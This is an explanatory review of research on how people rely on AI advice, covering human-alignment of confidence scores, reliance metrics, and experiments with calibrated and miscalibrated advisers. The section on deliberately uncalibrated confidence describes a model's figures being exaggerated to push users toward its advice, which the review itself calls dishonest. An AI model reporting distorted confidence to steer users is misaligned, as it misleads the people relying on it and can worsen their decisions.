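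A better model trained on the same inputs would not necessarily solve the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that it can arise even when the score is the exact probability of illness given the model's inputs. The doctor's confidence also depends on information missing from those inputs, such as how the patient answers her questions, and the score only averages over that information.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a user rational if her decisions are monotone. This is an unusual sense of the word, because a doctor who knew the four rates in the table would be irrational to follow a monotone rule. But a doctor rarely has such a table, and they argue that without one she is unlikely to discover the better rule.

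### Human-alignment

The proposed remedy is a property called human-alignment. A model is perfectly aligned with a user if the true rate of the outcome never falls when her confidence and the model's both rise or stay the same. A monotone decision rule can then do as well as any other. Any such fall is a violation, and its size measures the misalignment. The largest violation in the example is 0.4, among patients with a score of 60%, where the rate falls from 80% to 40% as the user's confidence rises.

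A model is α-aligned if no violation is larger than α, after setting aside a share of at most α/2 of the cases at each level of the user's confidence. Let g again be the gain from treating an ill patient and h the harm from treating a healthy one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that some monotone rule then has an average payoff within

α × (g + 1.5h)

of the best rule's. If the doctor scores 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, g and h are both 1, and the loss is at most 2.5α. An α of 0.02 would limit it to 0.05 per patient. In the example, α is 0.4 and the bound is 1, which rules nothing out, although the actual loss is only 0.05. The bound is therefore informative only when violations are small.

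Multicalibration, which corrects scores within each of many groups, ensures alignment if the groups are the levels of the user's own confidence. If the score is within α/2 of the true rate at every level, the errors in any two scores add up to at most α, so the case with the higher score can have a true rate at most α below the other's. In the example, the correction would replace the two scores with four. Patients about whom the doctor has low confidence would get 10% or 80%, and the others 70% or 40%. She could then apply her threshold to the score and be right 75% of the time. Because each patient belongs to only one level, the provider can run histogram binning separately in each.

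This requires the doctor to record her confidence before she sees the score. The corrected score already includes her opinion, so if she is fairly sure that a patient is ill, sees 40% and raises it because of her own view, she counts that view twice. Alignment ensures that a good monotone rule exists, but she may still use a different one.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for these patterns in 15,063 answers that 471 people had given in an earlier study. The participants judged the period of paintings, recognised cities in photographs, detected sarcasm, or guessed from census data whether someone had a high income. They answered first alone and then after seeing advice. The higher the model's confidence in an answer, the further people moved towards it, regardless of their first answer, which supports the assumption of monotone decisions. Advice improved their judgments in all four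 tasks, but they did better than the model's confidence alone only in the cities task, where alignment was best. This is weak evidence for the effect of alignment because the tasks differ in many other ways. The researchers called for an experiment that varies alignment within a single task.

### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, recruited 703 people for an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, the computer picked a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 cards from the pile, stated her confidence that the picked card was red, and guessed its colour. She then saw an AI's confidence that it was red and could change her guess. Players won a point if their final guess was right and lost one if it was wrong, and each point was worth £0.12.

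The AI was calibrated by design. For each confidence value, there were two piles, one with more red cards than the value implied and the other with fewer by the same number. For example, 46% corresponds to 30 red cards out of 65, so one pile might have had 40 red cards and the other 20.

To vary alignment, the experimenters kept the AI the same and changed which cards the players saw. One group saw a fair sample. A second saw a sample biased away from the AI's figure, so that a pile with more red cards than the figure implied looked even redder. A third saw a sample biased the opposite way. When the AI gave 46%, these players saw few red cards from the pile that had 40 and many from the pile that had 20, so their confidence tended to be low when the true chance was high. A fourth group saw cards chosen the same way as the third group's, but the experimenters had corrected the AI's figures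 within each of four levels of player confidence. The correction used data from 302 of the 703 participants, leaving about 100 players in each group.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured the following errors. The average violation counts pairs in the right order as zero.

| Cards shown | Average violation | Largest violation | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.0003 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI's figure | 0.0007 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
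| Biased towards the AI's figure | 0.0069 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased towards it, AI realigned | 0.0024 | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The group with the worst alignment had a lower calibration error than the two better-aligned groups, so a calibration check would not have singled it out.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared each guess with the majority colour in the pile, which is the best guess whatever sample the player saw. They also separated rounds by whether the first guess was already the best one. Comparing points directly would have been unfair, because the biased samples misled some groups more often than others.

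When players' first guess was wrong in this sense, the share who corrected it to the best guess was at least 0.15 higher in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned one. When their first guess was right, the share who ended with the best guess was 0.01 lower in one of the better-aligned groups and 0.02 lower in the other.

The rounds are still not fully comparable after this adjustment. In the worst-aligned group, the sample was biased towards the AI's figure, so when the sample misled a player, the AI's figure was often on the wrong side of 50% too. If the pile had 40 red cards and the AI gave 46%, both the sample and the AI pointed to black. In the group with the opposite bias, misleading samples tended to occur when the AI was right. The gain of 0.15 may therefore come largely from advice that was right when the player was wrong.

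The comparison between the third and fourth groups is cleaner, because their samples had the same bias and only the AI's figures differed. Realignment raised the share of best final guesses by just 0.02 whether the first guess was right or wrong, though the evidence for the improvement was strong in the first case and weak in the second. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from a finer correction or more calibration data, since their correction used only five bins per level and left violations of up to 0.12.

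The impossibility result also explains little of the difference between the groups. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that, even in the worst-aligned group, the best monotone rule would have been almost as accurate as the best rule of any kind. The players' guesses differed more between groups than these theoretical limits did. The instructions may also have affected how much players relied on the AI. Players learned that the AI saw every card in the pile but might make errors, although its figures carried less information than their own 21 cards.

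### Learning a rule from experience

A doctor who sees the outcomes of enough cases could learn when to follow the model. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) ask how much alignment would speed up this learning. In their setting, a learner sees her own confidence and the model's, makes a yes-or-no decision and then finds out the truth. Her total regret is the payoff she loses over all cases compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start.

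Without alignment, she has to learn about every combination separately. If she has 4 levels of confidence and the model uses 100 values, there are 400 combinations. Under perfect alignment, she needs only one cut-off on the model's confidence for each of her own levels, so she has 4 numbers to learn. For T cases, with H levels of her confidence and B values of the model's, the results are:

- Without alignment, total regret in the worst case grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T), whatever method she uses.
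- With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps it to the order of √(H × T × log T), however many values the model uses.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this by running learning algorithms on the data from the card game and from the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed cut-offs had lower regret than one that treated every combination separately, in all four card-game groups and in three of the four tasks. The data were not perfectly aligned, but the cut-off method requires only that the true rate rises with the model's confidence within each level of the user's confidence, which was roughly true except in the census task.

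The assumption can lower a learner's accuracy when it is false. In the example with four kinds of patient, a learner who looked for cut-offs would settle on the rule that is right 70% of the time and would never reach 75%, however much experience she had. A learner who kept a separate record for each combination would eventually reach 75%.

These tests show how fast an algorithm could learn from such data, but they included no human learners. The theory also assumes that the user finds out the truth whatever she decides. That is realistic for a doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive, but not for a bank, which never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

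### Deliberately uncalibrated confidence

A provider could also change the figures to suit how people react to them, even if this makes the figures false. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on the same four kinds of task. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

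People changed their response only about half of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would react to the advice and another to predict how far she would move. They then searched for the change to the advice that would make the predicted final answers best. If z is the logit of the original confidence, the new confidence is

σ(az + b) when z is positive, and σ(az − b) when z is negative

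Unlike Platt scaling, this pushes figures on both sides away from 50% and never changes which answer the advice favours. When a and b are both 1, for example, 60% becomes 80%, and every adjusted figure is either at least 73% or at most 27%. The search produced a large b, which made the advice overconfident.

In a further test, 50 new US participants did each task, and half of them saw the altered confidence figures. The altered figures improved final accuracy and participants' confidence in the right answer in nearly all tasks. Among British participants, final accuracy with the altered figures was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities.

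Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez offer their theory partly to explain this finding, but better alignment cannot explain it, because alignment depends only on the order of the model's confidence values, and the alteration does not change that order.

Under-reliance is a more likely explanation. In the paintings task, people working alone were right 64% of the time and the advice was right 90% of the time, yet people who saw the unaltered advice reached only about 76%. They had also learned that the advice was about 80% accurate, which understated its accuracy on this task. Anything that persuaded them to follow the advice more often would probably have helped. The gains were indeed larger in the paintings and cities tasks than in the two tasks where the advice was right 78% of the time.

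Exaggerating a model's confidence can help a user, as a simplified version of an argument by Vodrahalli and colleagues shows. Suppose that when a doctor and a model disagree, the model is right 70% of the time and its stated confidence is 70%. The doctor is 75% sure of her own answer and switches only if the model's figure is more than 10 points higher than hers. If she sees the accurate figure of 70%, she keeps her answer and is right 30% of the time. If she sees 86%, she switches and is right 70% of the time. If she were too ready to switch, an understated figure would help her instead. The right distortion therefore depends on the user, but Vodrahalli and colleagues applied the same one to everybody. Exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive, so it could do harm where the user is better than the model.

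Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and state that it is not suitable for practical use. Besides being dishonest, a false figure can lead to bad decisions when some errors do more harm than others. They chose the distortion to improve predictions, with no particular decision in mind. If the model reports a true probability of 60% as 80%, for example, a doctor who believes it and treats anyone above 70% will treat patients she should leave untreated. Realignment avoids this problem because it keeps the figures calibrated.

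Users may also adapt to exaggerated figures. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they could not discover that the figures were too high, and Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how behaviour changes over time. A doctor who sees outcomes would eventually notice that only 60% of the patients given an 80% chance of illness are ill. If she learned to read 80% as 60%, she would respond as she would to calibrated figures, and the benefit of the exaggeration would disappear. If she learned only that such figures are too high, she might also discount those of calibrated models.

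## How can good reliance be told from bad?

Exaggerating a model's confidence can help people who follow it too rarely, but it harms people who already follow it too often. Telling these two groups apart requires a standard of good reliance. The usual standard is based on the outcome of each case, so accepting advice that turns out to be wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting advice that turns out to be right is under-reliance.

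### Judging by the outcome

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects that users cannot know the outcome when they decide. It gives the hypothetical example of two identical loan applications that receive the same recommendation from a model. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, accepting the recommendation was appropriate in one case and over-reliance in the other, although nobody could have told the two applications apart.

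Even the best possible policy can look bad by this standard. Suppose a doctor and a model each diagnose 400 patients from scans. They agree on 160 patients and are right about all of them. They disagree on the other 240, and in each of those cases one of them is right:

| Scan | Patients | Model right, doctor wrong | Doctor right, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| Blurred | 120 | 30 | 90 |

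The doctor and the model are each right about 280 patients, or 70%, on their own. If the doctor has no other clue to who is right, she should follow the model on sharp scans and her own judgement on blurred ones. She would then diagnose 340 patients correctly, or 85%. Under the outcome standard, 30 of her decisions would still count as over-reliance and 30 as under-reliance, though she could not have avoided any of them.

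Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the standard can also mislead researchers. Suppose another doctor diagnoses 60 of 100 patients correctly and her model diagnoses 90 correctly. The model is right on 38 patients she gets wrong, and she is right on 8 it gets wrong. She accepts the model's advice for 34 of the 38 and for 7 of the 8, and ends with 87 correct diagnoses. Always following the model would have given her 90, so she seems to follow it too rarely. But by the standard she seems to follow it too often, because she accepted wrong advice 7 times and rejected right advice only 4 times.

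Fok and Weld prefer a standard they call strategy-graded reliance, under which a user should accept advice when she can expect the model to do better than she would. If she has been right 60% of the time and the model 99.999% of the time, accepting its advice when she is unsure is appropriate even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

A user who knows only her own track record and the model's can do no better than always follow whichever has the better record. To improve on that, she needs information that distinguishes one case from another. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know that it errs there. Similarly, a user who knows that a model rarely gives false alarms can accept its positive answers and check only the negative ones.

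Perfect reliance does not ensure good results either. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 classes. Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their model is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let both people tell when it is right. Both rely on it almost perfectly by the outcome standard, yet with its help Avery is right 82% of the time and Blake 55%.

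### Measuring the two errors separately

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned the outcome standard into a pair of measures. Each participant answers a question, sees the model's advice and answers again. The measures count only cases where the first answer differs from the advice, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows the same rule. The two measures are:

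relative AI reliance = times she switched to right advice / cases where her first answer was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times she kept her answer against wrong advice / cases where her first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose the doctor with 400 patients follows the model on 84 of the 120 sharp scans and 52 of the 120 blurred ones, chosen at random within each group. On average, she accepts 76 of the 120 correct pieces of advice (63 on sharp scans and 13 on blurred ones) and rejects 60 of the 120 incorrect ones (9 on sharp scans and 51 on blurred ones). Her relative AI reliance is 63% and her relative self-reliance is 50%. The best policy would score 75% on both. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that random errors make 100% unattainable in practice, but the two rates do not show the maximum a user could reach.

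Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when person and model together do better than either alone. Their condition for this is that the user rejects more wrong advice than right advice. The doctor meets it, because she rejects 60 pieces of wrong advice and 44 of right advice. But the condition ensures only that she does better than the model alone. To do better than she would without the model, she must also accept more right advice than wrong, and she accepts 76 pieces of right advice and 60 of wrong. She ends with 296 right diagnoses, 16 more than either she or the model would get alone.

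In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was wrong for half of the reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%. Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people did not simply follow the model more often. The evidence for this is weak, because the data are also compatible with a fall in self-reliance as large as the rise in AI reliance. Neither group was significantly more accurate with advice than without it.

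The two rates are still useful for comparing designs, because a change can improve one and worsen the other, which a single score could hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

An overall score can mislead because, when most advice is right, people can raise their score just by following more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and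 wrong advice. The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. It may reduce over-reliance by making people think harder, or it may make them stick to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that the second effect contributed to the low relative AI reliance in their experiment. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first answer before showing any advice, so most of this evidence concerns people who had already committed to an answer.

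### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues compare a user with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the same two answers, the user's unaided answer and the model's. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the user follows the model. For the doctor, it is 136 out of 240, or 57%. The appropriate reliance level is that of the ideal decision-maker, who follows the model only on the 120 sharp scans, or 50% of the disagreements, so the doctor over-relies on the model.

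To find out how much this costs her, the framework uses four quantities:

| Quantity | How the decision-maker chooses | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follows the same source, whichever is better on average | 0.70 |
| Rational benchmark | Follows the source more likely to be right in each case | 0.85 |
| Benchmark at the user's reliance level | Follows the model as often as the user does, but in the best cases for it | 0.83 |
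| User's performance | As the doctor did | 0.74 |

In the third row, a decision-maker who had to follow the model 136 times would choose all 120 sharp scans and 16 blurred ones. On a blurred scan the model is right 25% of the time and the doctor 75%, so following the model on 16 of them loses 8 right diagnoses on average. That leaves 332 right diagnoses out of 400, or 0.83.

The most that anyone could gain by choosing well between the two sources is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. It divides into three parts:

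- The doctor achieves (0.74 − 0.70) / 0.15, or 27%.
- Reliance loss, from following the model too often or too rarely, is (0.85 − 0.83) / 0.15, or 13%.
- Discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases, is (0.83 − 0.74) / 0.15, or 60%.

The doctor accepted wrong advice 60 times and rejected right advice 44 times. Someone who counted these outcomes might tell her to trust the model less. If she rejected its advice 16 more times at random, her reliance level would be exactly right, but she would get about two more patients wrong, because the advice she had been accepting was right 56% of the time. She needs to learn instead that the model does badly on blurred scans.

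Reliance loss is calculated as if the doctor chose perfectly in which cases to follow the model, so she cannot recover her 13% merely by changing how often she follows it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

They measure both losses in payoffs because a large departure from the appropriate reliance level may do little harm. If neither source had any information about the patients, for example, every reliance level would give about the same payoff.

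### A second look at three experiments

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three published experiments. The most revealing was *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, with advice from a model that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw the advice without an explanation, and others saw one of three kinds of explanation. In every condition, people with advice did better than people alone or the model alone, but explanations did not clearly help. Explanations raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance.

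People over-relied on the model in all conditions, following it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. But the benchmark at their reliance level was very close to the full benchmark, so following the model too often caused only a small loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and the explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. People beat both baselines but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help users recognise where the model is likely to fail, instead of adjusting their overall trust in it.

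In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a model that was much better at it than they were. The benchmark was only slightly above the baseline of always following the model, because people's own judgements added almost nothing to the model's. Participants did worse than that baseline. Given how often they followed the model, they would have done worse even if they had chosen perfectly when to follow it, so their reliance level was a serious problem. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was a poor test of whether people and models can complement each other.

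Guo and colleagues also compared two of its displays. Showing the model's accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as highlighting influential words, but to a lower discrimination loss. They suggest that people learned something from the accuracy figure about how the advice related to the truth. This is hard to confirm because the figure was the same for every review, so it could not by itself show which advice was wrong.

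In the third experiment, from 2021, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the model's prediction with the question, and others made their own prediction before seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in performance. Guo and colleagues point out that the baseline and benchmark differed between the two groups, so their raw scores were not directly comparable. People who predicted first did better relative to what was possible. Their reliance loss was lower and their discrimination loss slightly higher, which suggests that predicting first improved how often they followthe model but not their choice of when to follow it. This finding is less secure than the others because an appendix that repeats the analysis with a more cautious benchmark appears to state the opposite about reliance loss, although Guo and colleagues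 report that all their conclusions held.

### What the benchmark assumes

The ideal decision-maker knows how often each source is right in every kind of case. Participants in an experiment rarely know this, and the doctor may never have had a chance to learn that the model does badly on blurred scans. A large discrimination loss therefore shows room for improvement, but it does not show that users reasoned badly with what they knew. The ideal decision-maker also perceives everything in the case perfectly. Someone who did that could answer a logic question without the model, so part of the loss in Bansal and colleagues' experiment may reflect how hard the questions were.

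Researchers have to estimate the benchmark from data, and the estimate can overfit. If every case is different, as with hotel reviews, treating the sample as the true distribution gives the ideal decision-maker the outcomes in advance. Suppose researchers treated each of the 400 scans as unique. The benchmark would rise from 0.85 to 1, and the benchmark at the doctor's reliance level would rise from 0.83 to 0.96. Her discrimination loss would then appear to be 73% of the possible gain instead of 60%, and she would appear to have achieved only 13% of that gain. Like the outcome standard, this would blame her for errors she could not have foreseen.

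Guo and colleagues treat this estimate as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and use one rule for each group. More groups allow finer distinctions but leave fewer cases in each, so they choose the number of groups by checking the rules on data they did not use to form them. Their main results use the upper bound, but they also attributed most of the loss in Bansal and colleagues' experiment to discrimination when they used the lower bound.

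The framework allows only two choices, the person's answer or the model's. Guo and colleagues note that this does not suit numerical estimates, where a user may settle on a value between the two. The restriction can also be a problem for yes-or-no decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a disease for which a warning from either the person or the model alone implies only a 6.5% chance of illness, but two independent warnings can justify action. With a base rate of 1%, for example, two warnings would raise the chance to about 32%. If the treatment threshold is 30%, the person and the model would each recommend no treatment, but someone who combined their evidence would treat. A benchmark that can only choose between their recommendations misses this gain, and the reliance level excludes the case because the two agree.

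### How much does the model add?

Later work avoids the restriction by measuring information instead of choices. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), the same four researchers, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, define the value that a model adds to a person's decisions as

best payoff from using her decisions and the model's predictions − best payoff from using her decisions alone

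In the earlier example where a doctor's confidence and a model's combined badly, she could get 55% of diagnoses right using her confidence alone, 60% using only the model's, and 75% using both. Guessing would have given 50%. The model was therefore worth 10 percentage points on its own, but it added 20 points to what her confidence alone allowed. By contrast, *A Bayesian Framework* points out that a more accurate model may add little if it has improved on cases that people already judge well.

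Guo and colleagues used this measure on judgements of whether videos were genuine or computer-generated fakes. The model's predictions carried about 65% of the value of all the information they considered, and people's unaided judgements carried about 15%. The judgements of people who had seen the model's predictions carried only about 30%, so most of the value in the predictions was lost. Even the 30% overstates how well the participants did, because the measure counts what an ideal reader could extract from their answers. A person who was always wrong would get a perfect score, since the reader could reverse every answer.

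The measure can also show which information people neglect. Noticing a flickering face in a video would have improved people's judgements more than using the model's predictions, so a display could draw attention to the flicker.

An experiment with 421 people tested whether such displays help. Participants guessed the prices of 12 houses, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's estimate. Two models were about equally accurate, but only one used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them. Its estimates therefore contained more information that participants lacked. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw how each feature had affected the estimate, and others saw this along with highlights on the features that carried information people lacked.

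With the highlights, the model with more information to add reduced people's average error by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the other. Averaged over all three displays, the reductions were nearly equal, at 6.2 and 6.0 points. If the groups were about equal in size, the model with less to add must have helped slightly more without highlights, reducing error by about 6.3 points compared with 5.9. The extra information seems to have helped only when people could see where it was. The researchers built the difference between the models into the task, and they call for tests in real use.

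These estimates depend on a statistical model that predicts the outcome from the available information. Guo and colleagues warn that its probabilities must be calibrated, because the ideal decision-maker takes them at face value. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the approach, notes that the approach accounts only for interactions between information the researchers observed. If a doctor notices something about a patient that nobody recorded, the analysis cannot show how that observation would combine with the AI's prediction.

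## Do people decide better when they see a model's confidence?

A confidence score might help users who follow a model in the wrong cases tell its good advice from its bad. In experiments, people respond to the score, but their decisions improve much less reliably.

### Reliance changes, accuracy doesn't

Zhang and colleagues asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, first making their own prediction and then choosing between it and the model's. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five levels of model confidence between 50% and 100%, so uncertain cases were as common as confident ones.

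People who saw the model's confidence scores chose its answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, but the scores made little difference below that. People who didn't see the scores chose the model's answer at about the same rate at every confidence level. Yet final accuracy was about the same in both groups.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between people's errors and the model's. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. Participants could see from a low score that the model might be wrong, but they had no more accurate prediction to use instead.

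Suppose a model is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence and in 60% of the cases where it reports 60%. The two kinds of case are equally common. Two doctors follow the model's prediction when it reports 90% confidence and use their own judgement when it reports 60%.

| | Accuracy alone at 90% confidence | Accuracy alone at 60% confidence | Accuracy alone overall | Accuracy with the model |
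|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 80% | 55% | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| Second doctor | 55% | 80% | 67.5% | 85% |

Always following the model would give 75% accuracy. The first doctor does poorly on the same cases as the model, so she would do better to ignore the score and always follow the advice. The second doctor is equally accurate on her own, but the score adds 10 percentage points to her accuracy because she does well on the cases where the model does poorly.

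High scores couldn't help much either, because people seldom disagreed with the model in those cases. If a participant disagreed with it on 2 of the 8 cases at the highest confidence level, and seeing the score led her to switch to its answer on one more of them, she would gain at most one right answer in 40. An experiment with 36 people in each group could easily miss an effect of that size.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by hiding marital status from it and telling them it lacked this information. This made no clear difference to how much they trusted the model. But knowing marital status added little, since the model was right 84% of the time with it and 83% without it on ordinary test data. In a second experiment, nine people saw a chart instead of a confidence score. The chart showed how each attribute had contributed to the prediction.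 They switched to the model's prediction about equally often at every level of the model's confidence, but nine people are too few for a firm conclusion.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, also found no gain in accuracy when they showed the model's confidence to 50 people and withheld it from 44. They used the same income task with 20 cases. The model was right on 9 of the 10 cases where its confidence averaged 90%, and on 6 of the 10 where it averaged 60%. People who saw the scores made fewer errors when the advice was wrong but more errors when it was right. The scores may have reminded them that the model could be wrong and made them more cautious about all its advice.

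### Advisers that are too sure or not sure enough

The models in those two experiments were calibrated. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of confidence scores that are too high or too low. They asked 126 people to decide whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. A simulated AI was right on 70% of the photographs for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Participants did 10 practice tasks and then 30 more, answering first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer and confidence.

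Few people noticed when the AI's confidence scores were wrong. After the practice tasks, participants had to describe the AI as unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 12 of the 42 people with the unconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one chose correctly, fewer than the 14 expected from guessing. Most thought the AI was well calibrated. They had little evidence to judge by, because they had not learned which of their practice answers were right.

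A second experiment with another 126 people added "trust calibration support". Before the practice tasks, a message told participants whether the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident and explained the term with an example. Participants learned after each practice task whether their answer was right, and at the end they learned how accurate the AI had been. The table compares the two experiments. The accuracy gain is the accuracy of people's final answers minus that of their first answers, in percentage points.

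| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no support | Advice adopted, with support | Accuracy gain, no support | Accuracy gain, with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 | 8.0 |

Without support, an overconfident AI and an unconfident AI each lowered people's accuracy by around five points. Those with the overconfident AI adopted more wrong advice, and those with the unconfident AI rejected more correct advice.

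With support, about three-quarters of people described the miscalibrated AI correctly, but the support message had already given them the answer. The knowledge also didn't help them much. People with the overconfident AI adopted less of its wrong advice but also less of its right advice, and their accuracy gain hardly changed.

To use the warning well, participants had to correct the scores while continuing to trust the answers. Instead, they trusted both less. On a seven-point scale, trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 5.2 without the warning and 4.4 with it, though the AI was right equally often. Trust in the unconfident AI's predictions was also lower with the warning, at 4.4 instead of 5.0, even though learning that an adviser is right more often than its scores imply is a reason to follow it more.

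Li and colleagues ran the two experiments one after the other rather than randomly assigning participants to receive support, so other differences between the two samples could have affected the comparison. They also presented the message and the feedback together, so it is impossible to tell which of them reduced trust.

These results are more encouraging than those from the income task in one respect: people helped by the calibrated AI may have done better than the AI alone. Li and colleagues note that in earlier studies they often did not. In the photograph task, people working alone were right 65% of the time. If the group with the calibrated AI started near that average, its gain of 12 points took it to about 77%, well above the AI's 70%. People seem to have recognised some photographs that the AI got wrong, so their errors overlapped less with the AI's than in the income task.

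"Well calibrated" here means only that the AI's average confidence equalled its overall accuracy. An AI could meet this definition even if it was right 55% of the time when it reported 85% confidence, and 85% of the time when it reported 55%. Individual scores differed from the average by up to 15 points, and their usefulness depends on whether correct answers tended to get higher scores than incorrect ones.

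### Calibrated puzzles

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, found a much larger effect that depended on which answers had the higher confidence labels. The study gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people in a pilot study had been right on about 26%. Advice with "calibrated" confidence raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with only 2 for advice with "miscalibrated" confidence.

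But the researchers applied "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" to single answers. They called an answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Of the answers to the 20 puzzles, 8 were calibrated in this sense, 7 were miscalibrated and 5 had medium confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues do not define calibration as agreement between probabilities and frequencies. If a model that is perfectly calibrated in that sense gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, 10 will be wrong, and their definition counts all 10 as miscalibrated. A model could avoid such cases only if it could identify exactly which of its answers were wrong, and then it could withhold them.

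The experiment varied how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Fregosi and colleagues note that cognitive psychologists call this ability metacognitive sensitivity, and cite a 2025 paper on it by Li and Steyvers. It is the resolution of a model's confidence in its own answers. One measure of it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 0 means that every wrong answer has higher confidence than every right one.

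This example shows how sensitivity and calibration each affect decisions. Five models each answer 70 of 100 cases correctly. A doctor is right 60% of the time on every kind of case. She follows a model when its confidence is above 60% and otherwise uses her own judgement.

| The model's confidence | ECE | Sensitivity | Doctor's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 70 |
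| 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 50% for the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 | 75 |
| 99% and 80% for the same two groups | 0.20 | 0.74 | 70 |
| 90% for the 70 right answers, 50% for the 30 wrong ones | 0.22 | 1 | 88 |
| 50% for the 70 right answers, 90% for the 30 wrong ones | 0.62 | 0 | 42 |

The first two models are calibrated, but only the second helps the doctor decide when to overrule it. The third separates its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones as well as the second does, but it is overconfident, so she never overrules it. Correcting its scores would give her the extra five right answers.

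The last two rows correspond to the calibrated and miscalibrated puzzles. The fourth model is the most useful to the doctor, though its calibration error is slightly higher than the overconfident model's. It is always right at 90% confidence and always wrong at 50%, so its confidence does not match its accuracy at either level.

The result of Fregosi and colleagues therefore follows from people's tendency to accept high-confidence advice and reject low-confidence advice. This led them to accept right answers and reject wrong ones on the calibrated puzzles, and to do the opposite on the miscalibrated ones. The difference between 20 points and 2 shows how much it matters that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it compares two extremes, and real models fall between them.

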